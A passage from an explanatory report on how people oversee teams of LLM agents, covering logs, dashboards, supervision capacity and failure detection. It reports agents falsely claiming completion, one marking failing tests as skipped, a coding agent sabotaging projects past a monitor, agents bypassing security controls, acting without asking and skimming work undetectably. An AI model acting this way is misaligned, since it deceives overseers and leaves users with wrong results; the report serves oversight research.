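These needs conflict if everyone gets the same view. One participant complained that agents "talk a lot" and wanted a way to jump to particular parts of the exchange. A record in layers could offer this, with each entry linking to the more detailed one below it:

| Layer | Contents | In the laptop case | Main readers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Outcome | Result and open questions | Buy from X; tax status unconfirmed | User |
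| Contributions | What each agent supplied, used or not | Price agent: €900. Terms agent: €1,080, unused | User, auditor |
| Steps | Inputs, outputs and links for each action | Orchestrator received two prices for X and passed on one | Developer, auditor |
| Raw log | Full messages, tool results and settings | Vendor X's quote, both complete reports | Developer, auditor |

The contributions layer would have helped the firm most, because it shows 900 and 1,080 euros side by side, so the user doesn't have to read a log. Software should build it directly from the log, with an entry for every agent. If the orchestrator wrote it, the tax note might be lost again. The interviews collected opinions and didn't test any displays, so it is unclear whether users would notice the conflict in such a record.

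### The record and the agent's own account

Users can also ask an agent what it did. The answer may be useful, but it is a different kind of evidence from a log. Wang and colleagues distinguish between links that the surrounding software recorded automatically, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared. They consider the last kind the weakest. If the analyst said it had compared the full cost of both offers, a user could check the log and see that it had received only the summary.

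Wang and colleagues also class the reasoning that many models write before answering as a declaration, because the model produced the text and nobody observed the computation behind it. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on stored information it never mentions. Written reasoning belongs in the log as one of the agent's outputs, but it is an incomplete record of how the agent reached its answer.

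Agents' statements about responsibility need particular caution. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents to play a game that 764 people had played before. In each round, each partner chose one of nine locations, where better rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair shared the result for the midpoint of their choices, and each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

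Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the difference was smaller (0.03 for agents and 0.08 for people, on a scale from 0 to 1). People who gave more weight to their partner's results showed less of this bias. Among agents the connection was weaker, and it was no longer detectable once the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were. The agents' answers about responsibility were therefore a poor guide to how they compromised. Agents did take more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, so their answers were not arbitrary.

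Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight. Their evidence comes from one older model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in an artificial game. They studied how agents shared out responsibility, not whether agents described their actions correctly. The result is therefore a better reason to distrust what an orchestrator says about who made a mistake than what it says about which reports it received, which the user can check against the log anyway.

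A log can settle which agent did what only if the agents cannot alter it. The systems Wang and colleagues reviewed do not report signatures or other protection against later changes, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. At a minimum, the software that runs the agents should write the log and keep it where no agent has permission to edit it.

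## Keeping an overview while the agents work

The log lets a user reconstruct what the agents did, but a user who wants to step in before the job ends has to follow events as they happen. Researchers who study how people operate machines call this ability situation awareness. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives its three usual levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The paper is about people supervising several drones, but the levels also fit a team of software agents.

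In the laptop case, a user at the first level sees that the price agent and the terms agent have finished, the analyst is working and the reviewer has not started. A row of status lights covers only this level. At the second level, the user understands that the reviewer is idle because it needs the comparison, and that the analyst is using a price for X that another agent's report contradicts. At the third level, the user expects a recommendation within minutes and knows that it will be wrong unless somebody corrects the price first.

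A user's awareness can decline when several agents compete for attention and keep the user too busy. According to Cummings and Mitchell, it can also decline when the user has little to do and becomes bored and complacent. A user whose agents have asked for nothing all morning may know no more about the job than one who has been answering questions constantly.

### What the overview should show

An overview should show progress against the plan, which agents are waiting for which others, what needs the user now, and what has changed since the user last looked. Suppose the firm's user looked at 10:30 and comes back at 10:44. The orchestrator sent its summary to the analyst at 10:42 and has a question about delivery:

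| Agent | Progress against the plan | Waiting for | Needs the user | New since 10:30 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Price agent | Finished | Nothing | No | X €900, Y €1,000 |
| Terms agent | Finished | Nothing | No | X comes to €1,080 with tax |
| Orchestrator | Summary sent | Analyst, reviewer | Is delivery in six weeks acceptable? | Summary lists X at €900 |
| Analyst | Comparing offers | Nothing | No | Started at 10:42 |
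| Reviewer | Not started | Analyst's comparison | No | No change |

All five agents are on schedule, and the only sign of trouble is in the last column, where X has two prices. That column, like the list of contributions in the record, should therefore come directly from the workers' reports and not from the orchestrator. It also has to depend on when each person last looked, since a colleague who looked at 10:40 needs a shorter list.

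The "waiting for" column should name the missing item as well as the agent. This lets the user distinguish a reviewer waiting for a comparison due in five minutes from one that needs help because nobody is writing the report it is waiting for.

### How developers keep track of several sessions

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence on how people supervise several agents. In June 2026, the researchers interviewed 14 experienced programmers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, half of them doctoral students on internships. The developers mostly ran separate coding sessions and coordinated them themselves, without an orchestrator. Eight usually had three sessions open. The developers had started running several sessions to fill the time they would have spent waiting for one agent, but supervision soon took up that time. One developer with five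 or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

The researchers grouped the developers' habits into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Planning meant dividing the work before opening a session, and often choosing one main task to watch closely while the others ran in the background. Eleven of the 14 developers isolated the sessions by splitting the code or the tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

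Seven developers kept logs of decisions and results in text files, partly for themselves and partly to give to the next session. One of them had returned to a window without such notes and could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given there. Ten of the fourteen developers arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, while the other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With either arrangement, developers often missed updates when they turned away even briefly.

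Triage means deciding which agent needs attention first. The developers usually intervened because an agent had finished, had asked for clarification, had hit an error, or was taking unexpectedly long, such as when a two-minute installation was still running after ten minutes. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these most often. They would return to a session and find it stuck on an unanswered question. An agent waiting for an answer produces no output, so in a small window it probably looks much like one that has finished.

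### Testing a dashboard for several agents

Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, to support the five practices. It proposes a plan that shows which tasks depend on each other, records each session and displays the tasks in three columns: done, running now and next. A language model checks the logs for long inactivity, errors and questions. If it finds any of these, the agent's card blinks and shows a one-line explanation. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to verify the result before the card moves to "done".

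In August 2026, 16 of the company's researchers and engineers tried the tool. Each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with only the usual GitHub Copilot tools, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and project. Each project had six tickets (small programming assignments) and a limit of 20 minutes. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
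| :- | -: | -: |
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Tracking every agent took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

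Throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at once at their peak. The last two rows show no statistically significant change. Participants noticed far more often that an agent needed attention, but they did not feel better able to fix the problem. Nine participants saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without it.

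The interviews suggest a reason. Some participants said that checking each session by hand had kept its details fresh in their minds, and one described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Another felt inclined to keep moving forward and asked the agents fewer follow-up questions. The ratings fit this account. The dashboard clearly helped participants follow overall progress, with rated awareness rising from 3.44 to 6.06. It probably helped less with knowing what each agent was working on, where the rating rose only from 4.00 to 5.06 and the increase narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

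The 63% covers only writing the code, since nobody had to review or merge the changes. In ordinary work, checking would take up some of the time saved. Almost all the participants called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running parallel sessions, and in 20 minutes they had little time to forget what an agent was doing. The experiment also tested ParallelPilot as a whole, so it can't show whether the plan or the dashboard helped more. But it may understate the benefit, because six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first went on to apply what they had learned when they worked without it, and anyone who finished all six tickets early had nothing left to do.

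### Finding out what one agent has been doing

When an alert sends the user to an agent, the user first has to work out what that agent has done so far. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, measured how long this takes with two displays. One was AgentGUI, which divides an agent's record into an activity feed, a timeline, a terminal view and a list of files. The other was Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent they used.

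Eight people each studied two finished runs, one in each display. In one run an agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved the instructions for answering medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions per run, for example about which files the agent had produced or how long it had spent on each step. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which run appeared in which display. With AgentGUI, the average time per question fell 38%, from 145 to 90 seconds. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, although one score of 50% on the standard viewer accounts for part of that gain. Both displays contained the same kinds of information, so the improvement seems to come from the layout.

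The participants were a small and fairly uniform group, and they read finished records instead of supervising agents at work. The result therefore supports a better layout for individual records but does not show that AgentGUI helps anyone manage a live team. Even at the faster time, a user with one such question about each of five agents would need seven and a half minutes to answer them all.

### How many agents one person can supervise

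Robotics researchers have a formula, called fan-out, for the number of machines that one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the share of the user's time that one robot takes up. Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and then needs 4 minutes of attention. It takes up 4 of every 16 minutes, or a quarter of the user's time, so one person can handle four:

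fan-out = time alone ÷ time per intervention + 1 = 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4

The added 1 is the agent that the user is attending to while the other three work alone. Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include the time a machine spends waiting for attention. If each agent waits 2 minutes before the user gets to it, the answer falls to three:

fan-out = 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3

Both results are upper limits. A user with four agents on the first schedule would be busy every minute, with no time for other work or for looking at the overview. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would occupy 75% of the user's time if none of them has to wait, or 67% if each waits 2 minutes per round. For a user who also has other duties, two agents would be a more realistic start.

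In their own experiment, twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones with one of four levels of automated help. Including the waiting time in the formula lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, occurred because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed anything. Queues behind other drones accounted for much less of it. Only three people used each level of help, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern matches the developers' unanswered questions. It also suggests that users may gain more capacity by noticing problems sooner than by solving them faster.

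The formula is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used it to choose fleet sizes and counted the time needed to regain awareness as part of each intervention. The limit varies widely with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in an early study with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would keep one operator busy for only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

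### Why language-model agents strain the formula

The extended formula assumes that the machines are alike and independent, but the laptop agents are neither. A question from the terms agent can hold up the analyst and the reviewer, while one from the reviewer delays only the final step. Interventions also vary in length. Confirming a delivery date takes seconds, but judging a comparison of two offers may take 20 minutes, so an average of 4 minutes is a poor estimate for either task.

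It can also be hard to tell when an agent's time alone has ended. The simple robots in *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) stopped when they hit an obstacle, but a language-model agent can continue to produce plausible work after a mistake. Olsen and Goodrich had already described a similar problem in robots, where one that is quickly approaching its target seems to be doing well but may be heading into a dead end. If nobody notices an agent's mistake, its time alone looks longer than it was, and the formula gives too high a number.

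When Olsen and Wood first measured how long robots could run unattended under test conditions, the times were much longer than in actual use, because users did not trust the robots and stepped in early. Users of fluent language-model agents may make the opposite mistake and leave them alone for too long.

Interventions probably also take longer as the team grows, because the user has more agents to choose between and more details to recall. Adding a fifth agent can therefore increase the time needed for the other four. But language-model agents may do better than the formula suggests in one respect, because an agent waiting for an answer can often work on another part of its task.

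Users can time their own interventions over a few jobs and put the results into the formula. This can show that a plan to run ten agents is unrealistic, though it will not give them the right number.

### Watching the agents or talking to the orchestrator

A user can avoid much of this work by talking only to an orchestrator. Groth (2026), a developer who runs a software company alone, describes this change in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*. Groth used to copy bug reports from one agent's session to another and try to remember which agent was changing which code. Now each product has an orchestrator that starts the sessions, collects the agents' questions and brings them to Groth in one conversation. A further orchestrator above these follows up on stalled work and sends a single digest each morning.

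How well this works depends on the model. Groth ran the first version in OpenAI's Codex for about a month, but still often opened individual sessions because the orchestration "wasn't quite there". Groth then moved the same setup to Claude Opus 5.5 and found that the new model delegated and followed up much more reliably. In two weeks, the agents made 2,028 commits to one app, more than it had received in the previous five years. Commit counts measure activity rather than quality, and Groth's earlier commits often covered a day or more of work.

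When the orchestrator is the user's only contact, the user no longer has to choose between agents, carry information from one to another or reread an agent's session before answering its question. But the user sees only what the orchestrator passes on. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that agents send their requests for human input to the orchestrator, which decides whether to escalate them to a person. This spares the user trivial questions, but if the orchestrator wrongly holds back a request, the user may never learn of it.

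| | Watching each agent | Talking only to the orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Attention needed | Grows with every agent | One conversation |
| Questions | All of them, including trivial ones | Those the orchestrator passes on |
| Conflicting reports | Visible to a user who reads both | Visible if the orchestrator mentions them |
| Stalled agent | Visible if the user looks | Depends on the orchestrator noticing |
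| Stepping in | User already knows some details | User has to catch up first |

In the laptop case, a user who talked only to the orchestrator would answer the question about delivery, receive the recommendation and never hear of the 1,080 euros. A user who watched the agents directly could catch the problem, but only if they read both workers' reports and remembered the price in one while reading the other.

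A reasonable compromise is for the user to give instructions through the orchestrator but keep an overview that software builds from the log. The user can then open the few reports the result depends on. For the laptop comparison, these are the short reports from the price agent and the terms agent, which contain all the information needed.

### Choosing which agent comes first

Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways to decide which robot gets the user's attention next. The system can present the robots in turn, which takes the user no effort but ignores urgency. The user can choose from a summary of all the robots, which usually leads to better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. The software can also rank them by need, which takes the user almost no effort, but a poor measure of need can make ranking worse than taking turns. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress,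 for example, one with a broken wheel will always come first, even when the best decision is to abandon it. An AI agent that repeatedly fails to open a vendor's website could stay at the top of a dashboard in the same way.

Ranking agents one at a time also ignores how their questions affect one another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents with separate tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. The researchers proved that no rule based on each task separately is optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers by an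 average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the software has the correct odds of a search succeeding, so users should not expect the same savings. Two of its results are still useful as rules of thumb. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive before the agent needs it, and an agent that finds the answer itself should withdraw the question. The orchestrator could therefore ask about delivery while the analyst is still calculating, and cancel the question if it found the firm's deadline in an earlier email.

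### What deserves an interruption

An interruption takes more of the user's time than answering the agent does, because the user also has to recall what the agent was doing and afterwards return to their previous work. This extra time is difficult to measure. The software Cummings and Mitchell used could detect when an operator turned to a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

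Alerts can also draw attention away from more urgent problems. One display in the drone experiment highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users fixated on these predicted problems and lost track of drones that already needed help. They had more trouble than people with a simpler timeline, although again only three people used this display.

It therefore makes sense to interrupt the user only when an agent cannot continue, when it is about to do something hard to undo, or when new information contradicts work in progress. Reports of completed tasks and questions that aren't holding up any work can wait until the user next looks at the overview, and routine steps can stay in the log. An alert should also give its reason. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users may need longer to understand a situation if they don't know why the software chose it. For the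 laptops, a useful alert would read, "Two prices for vendor X: €900 and €1,080 with tax. The analyst is using €900. Open both reports."

The delivery question does not meet this standard at 10:44, because the analyst can compare prices without the answer. It becomes urgent only when the orchestrator is ready to write its recommendation.

### Approval fatigue

Users who receive too many requests may stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's next step pay less and less attention to what they are approving. The paper connects this with the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Fewer requests reduce the fatigue but can also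 leave the user less familiar with the work.

Their position paper draws much of its support from developers' own accounts and from research on other kinds of automation. Long and colleagues cite an experiment that gives more direct evidence that people overlook warnings. More than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that sabotaged their project, and 94% failed to detect the sabotage. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. The experiment shows that a visible warning is often not enough, though it doesn't show that fatigue was the cause.

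*Agent-Native Applications* suggests letting agents do routine work freely within limits set in advance and reserving review for decisions where human judgment matters. Mitchell and colleagues add that these decisions should include some deliberate friction, so that the user has to think before answering. They also recommend training people to recognise fatigue and rotating the person in charge.

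The firm could let its agents browse and request quotes without asking, and require approval only for the order. Because an "approve" button would be easy to press without thinking, the approval form could instead ask the user to open X's quote and type in the price of one laptop including tax.

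## Noticing that an agent has failed

An overview can alert the user to a problem only if the agents' work shows some sign of it. A crash is one such sign, but an agent can also fail silently, which means that it carries on or reports success after failing and no error signal appears. The laptop recommendation was a silent failure.

### Seven kinds of failure and how to spot them

A user who suspects a problem seldom knows its cause yet, so it helps to sort failures by their visible signs:

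| Failure | Visible sign | Check that exposes it | Likely false alarm |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Crash or refusal | Error message, or a reply declining the task | Read the last entries in the trace | A tool error that the agent gets past by itself |
| Stall | No new entries in the trace | Find out what the agent is waiting for | A long download or calculation |
| Loop | The same step over and over | Compare the inputs and results of the repeated steps | A second attempt with corrected inputs |
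| Drift from the brief | Work nobody asked for, or a missing condition | Compare the actions and output with the brief | A sensible change of plan |
| Overstepped authority | A file, message or order outside the agent's permissions | Compare the logged actions with the permissions | Permission that the user gave but nobody recorded |
| False report of completion | "Done", but part of the result is missing | Open the result and run the test of completion | A result saved in an unexpected place |
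| Plausible wrong output | None | Compare it with a source that the agents did not write | Two correct figures calculated on different bases |

Crashes are easy to notice, but they seem to cause only a small share of persistent failures. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, classified 648 model-task pairs in which all three attempts failed. In 8.2% of them, the agent never recovered from a tool error. The most common failure, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the supplied data, which can easily produce a tidy, confident answer.

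An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence, even when a test supports it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples from users' accounts. One agent reported finishing work on 15 files but had not made the change in one of them. Another, asked to make failing tests pass, marked them to be skipped. The user should therefore open the result, and the agent should not be able to edit the test used to decide whether it has finished.

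The failure in the last row of the table is the hardest to notice, because the analyst's total of 36,000 euros for vendor X looks like a correct total. The user can find the error only by checking the total against the quote, but a difference between two figures does not prove an error. For example, 900 and 1,080 euros are both correct prices for the same laptop, one without tax and one with it.

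### What users report

Mittal and colleagues' October 2026 study examines agent failures as users describe them. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities. Three of these focus on programming, and the other five discuss AI agents more broadly. A language model found failures in 4,367 of the posts, and the researchers sorted the 6,623 separate incidents into 23 categories. They counted an incident as a failure if the agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want, but not if it simply lacked the ability. The study gives no separate figures for teams of agents.

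| Group | Share of incidents | Categories |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress 15.4%, uses too many resources 9.1%, stops too early 4.5% |
| Following instructions | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction 13.0%, departs from the expected course 11.5%, makes an unsuitable plan 1.8%, fails to adapt 0.5% |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its actions 10.3%, the state of its surroundings 3.2%, its tools 3.1% or its sources 0.8% |
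| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Does extra work 7.5%, acts without asking 4.2%, bypasses a security control 1.3%, asks needlessly 1.2%, leaves its role 0.8%, delegates too freely 0.6% |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds too certain 3.6%, gives in to the user 1.4%, flatters or over-apologises 1.3%, overrates its own work 0.5% |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to people or tools that should not have it |
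| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes the check without doing the job |

These shares reflect what people post about and are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced each failure, so 14 to 17 people judged each category. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, and 13 of 16 had seen one flatter or apologize excessively, though together these make up under 3% of the Reddit incidents. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress. Far fewer had seen an agent bypass a security control (5 of 17), pass a check without doing the job (4 of 17) or expose information (1 of 14). Across all 23 categories, the Reddit and survey rankings had almost no correlation.

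Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Bypassed security controls, actions taken without asking and false reports of work were among those rated both severe and hard to notice. People who had not experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it about half a point less noticeable, on a five-point scale, than people who had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues take this as a sign that users may lack the visibility they need to recognise failures.

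There are at least two other explanations. Experience may teach people where to look, since someone who has once found a file unchanged after an agent reported "done" will probably open the next one. The comparison may also be skewed, because people can report a failure only if they noticed it. Someone who didn't notice that their agent had skipped a step would honestly answer that this had never happened to them. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but the last one is a reason for experienced users not to trust their own sense of how easily they would spot a problem.

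Memory is also an unreliable guide to how agents can fail. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 failure categories. A user who checks agents' work against a written list will therefore probably look for more kinds of failure than one who relies on memory.

### What researchers find in the logs

Users can report only the failures they notice. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for failures in the records of agent teams instead. They collected 1,642 of these records, called traces, from seven frameworks (software for building and running such teams). Human experts helped work out a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 150 traces, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. The agents ran on models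 from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all now several generations old.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
| :- | :- | -: |
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
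| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | under 1% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
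| | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |

In these terms, the orchestrator in the laptop case withheld information and the reviewer checked incompletely. Withholding is the rarest failure on the list. It may have seldom happened in these systems, or a model reading a long log may tend to overlook what is missing from it. Verification failures are the smallest of the three categories, but their importance is greater than their share because a working check can also stop errors of the other kinds.

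Later studies have applied the list to newer models, though in different kinds of systems, so nobody should read their shares as a trend. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, tested single agents that had to find the cause of computer outages. The failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones was checking the result wrongly:

| Model | Failed runs with a wrong check | Successful runs with a wrong check |
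| :- | -: | -: |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves a faulty final answer has also failed the task. Repeated steps, the most common failure in both studies, differed little in frequency between the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, they occurred in 71% of one group and 59% of the other. MAST classifies repetition as a system design failure, but single agents also repeat steps, so a better division of labour alone is unlikely to eliminate it.

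*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that verification failures remained common on programming tasks in every arrangement it tested. When an outside rule decided when an agent should consult a stronger model, the agents often ignored the advice, which was a further kind of failure. The list of failures also doesn't suit every team. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps assume a shared process, and do not arise in that form when each agent holds its own context.

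A team can also fail internally and still deliver the right answer. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested teams designed for one subject, such as law, on another, such as science. The study used the small model GPT-OSS-20B and had a larger model label 100 logs. Role violations, repeated steps, ignored messages and similar breakdowns made up 59.1% of the failures, yet accuracy often stayed reasonable because the individual agents could solve the question alone. In one case, a validator agent ignored what it had received and worked out the answer again. A user who judged that team by its correct answers would have believed that the validator was checking the other agents' work.

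### How an error spreads

Even reliable agents produce an unreliable result if each depends on the one before. Suppose a job has five steps, each of which is correct 95% of the time when everything before it was correct:

chance that all five are correct = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The other 23% of jobs contain at least one error, which reaches the user unless it is corrected. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to calculate how many steps can pass between checks. If each step is 95% reliable, 13 steps in a row have at least an even chance of all being correct. A user who wants a 90% chance would have to check after every two steps. These figures come from a model, and few users know how reliable their agents' steps are. The model is also pessimistic in one respect, because later agents sometimes fix earlier mistakes.

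Now suppose an independent checker examines the result and catches 60% of the errors:

undetected failures = 23% × 0.4 ≈ 9%

Out of 100 jobs, 77 are correct and 23 fail. The checker catches 14 of the failures, which somebody still has to repair, and the other 9 reach the user unnoticed. The checker may also reject good work. If it wrongly flags one correct result in ten, it raises about 8 false alarms in addition to the 14 correct warnings, so more than a third of its warnings are mistaken. Users who learn this may start to ignore all the warnings.

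The 60% figure holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the workers' mistakes. If half of the failures come from an error the checker shares, it catches none of those and 60% of the rest, or 30% overall, and the undetected failures rise from 9% to 16%. A checker that runs on the workers' model may misread an ambiguous clause the same way they did, and one that reads only the workers' sources will miss the same facts.

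Adding checkers does not solve the problem of shared sources. Li and colleagues show that if a correct run and an incorrect run leave identical records, no number of monitors that read only those records can tell the runs apart. Their example is a reference to a scientific paper, which looks the same whether or not the paper exists. Only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

The firm's reviewer checked the analyst's spreadsheet and correctly confirmed that 40 × 900 is 36,000, that 40 × 1,000 is 40,000 and that the difference is 4,000. It might have caught nearly every arithmetic error, but it could not have caught the missing tax, because the spreadsheet would have looked the same if vendor X's price had included it. Ten reviewers with the same spreadsheet would all have approved it. A single reviewer on the same model could have found the mistake if it had also been given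 vendor X's quote.

Approval from an agent that checked the wrong thing can make an error look safer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents estimating a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the sequence produced a confident estimate that the evidence did not support.

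How far an error spreads depends on the agents as well as the number of steps, since each agent may adopt, revise or reject what it receives. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six arrangements of agents running on Qwen models, including a sequence, a debate and a hierarchy. They measured how each agent responded to a faulty input and combined these measurements to predict how strongly the whole team would react. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They also used the measurements to choose one agent to receive documents retrieved from outside the team. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without such documents and used 16% more tokens. The tasks were factual questions, for which outside documents are especially useful, but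 the same was true of the laptop purchase.

### What software can detect

Time limits and step limits are the simplest automatic checks. A time limit catches stalls and a step limit ends loops, but both can also stop an agent that is only slow. An alarm for every repeated step would have interrupted more than half of the successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash. It is better to flag repeated calls with the same inputs and no new result, since Jha and colleagues found that most repetitions were failed calls that the agent had not corrected. Alarms for departures from the plan can also interrupt good work. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its stated plan in more than half of the cases, sometimes because new evidence had made the plan obsolete.

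Many systems retry after an error, which can hide a failure for longer. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five kinds of failure in a chain of calculations performed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. All three models always recovered from faulty tool calls, but never from misleading material in their context or an action taken too early. Retrying with the fault still present only reproduced the error and delayed its detection. A second identical failure is therefore a good reason to alert the user instead of starting a third attempt.

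Fixed rules can check each handoff without a language model. *Maat* (2026) proposes checks for required fields and for facts that change between one agent and the next. If the firm had required every price to carry a "tax included" field, the orchestrator's summary would have failed the check at 10:42, before the analyst started. A rule that compared prices across reports would have flagged 900 and 1,080 euros, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever one agent quoted a list price and another a discounted price. Someone has to think of each required field in advance, and a firm that had thought to ask about tax might not have made the mistake.

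A language model can look for less predictable failures. The judge that Cemri and colleagues used agreed with human experts on 94% of its decisions, but most failure modes are absent from most traces, so even a judge that rarely reported a failure would usually be right. It is more informative that 83% of the failures it reported were real and that it found 77% of those the experts had marked. Developers can accept more missed failures in exchange for fewer false reports, or the reverse. Mittal and colleagues set their Reddit classifier to report only confident findings. On average across the categories, 95% of its reports were then correct, but it missed about a third of the failures. The classifier was applied to people's complaints, which is probably easier than finding a failure nobody has described.

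Anomaly detection learns what normal runs look like, so it doesn't need a list of failures. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector on measurements such as duration, token use and number of tool calls, and another on the meaning of what the agents write. Each detector learns to reconstruct the record of a normal run, and a poor reconstruction triggers an alarm. A language model then classifies the alarm and can dismiss it as harmless. The first detector is suited to catching loops and early stops, and the second to catching drift and lost context. The system is not designed mainly for verification failures, which may show up only indirectly, for example in an unusually short check.

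The laptop run would probably have passed as normal, because every agent worked for the usual time and wrote the usual kind of report. A firm that rarely buys laptops would also have few earlier runs to learn from, and an unusual but correct purchase could trigger a false alarm.

### Weaker work without a signal

An agent can also put less effort into a task without making an error that these methods detect. Suppose the terms agent reads the first two pages of each vendor's conditions closely and skims the rest. The trace would show that it opened both documents, and its report could have the usual length and format. Time limits and rules about required fields would not catch this, and a model that judged only the report would find little wrong with it.

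To measure such a drop in effort, the firm would need several comparable tasks and a fixed way to grade the results. A firm that rarely buys laptops is unlikely to have either.

A user can still ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. The brief for the terms agent could require the exact clause and page number for each vendor's tax, delivery and warranty conditions, and the user or a simple program could look up two of the six at random. An agent that had only skimmed the conditions would have trouble passing that check, whatever its reason for skimming.

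## Finding where a failure began and repairing it

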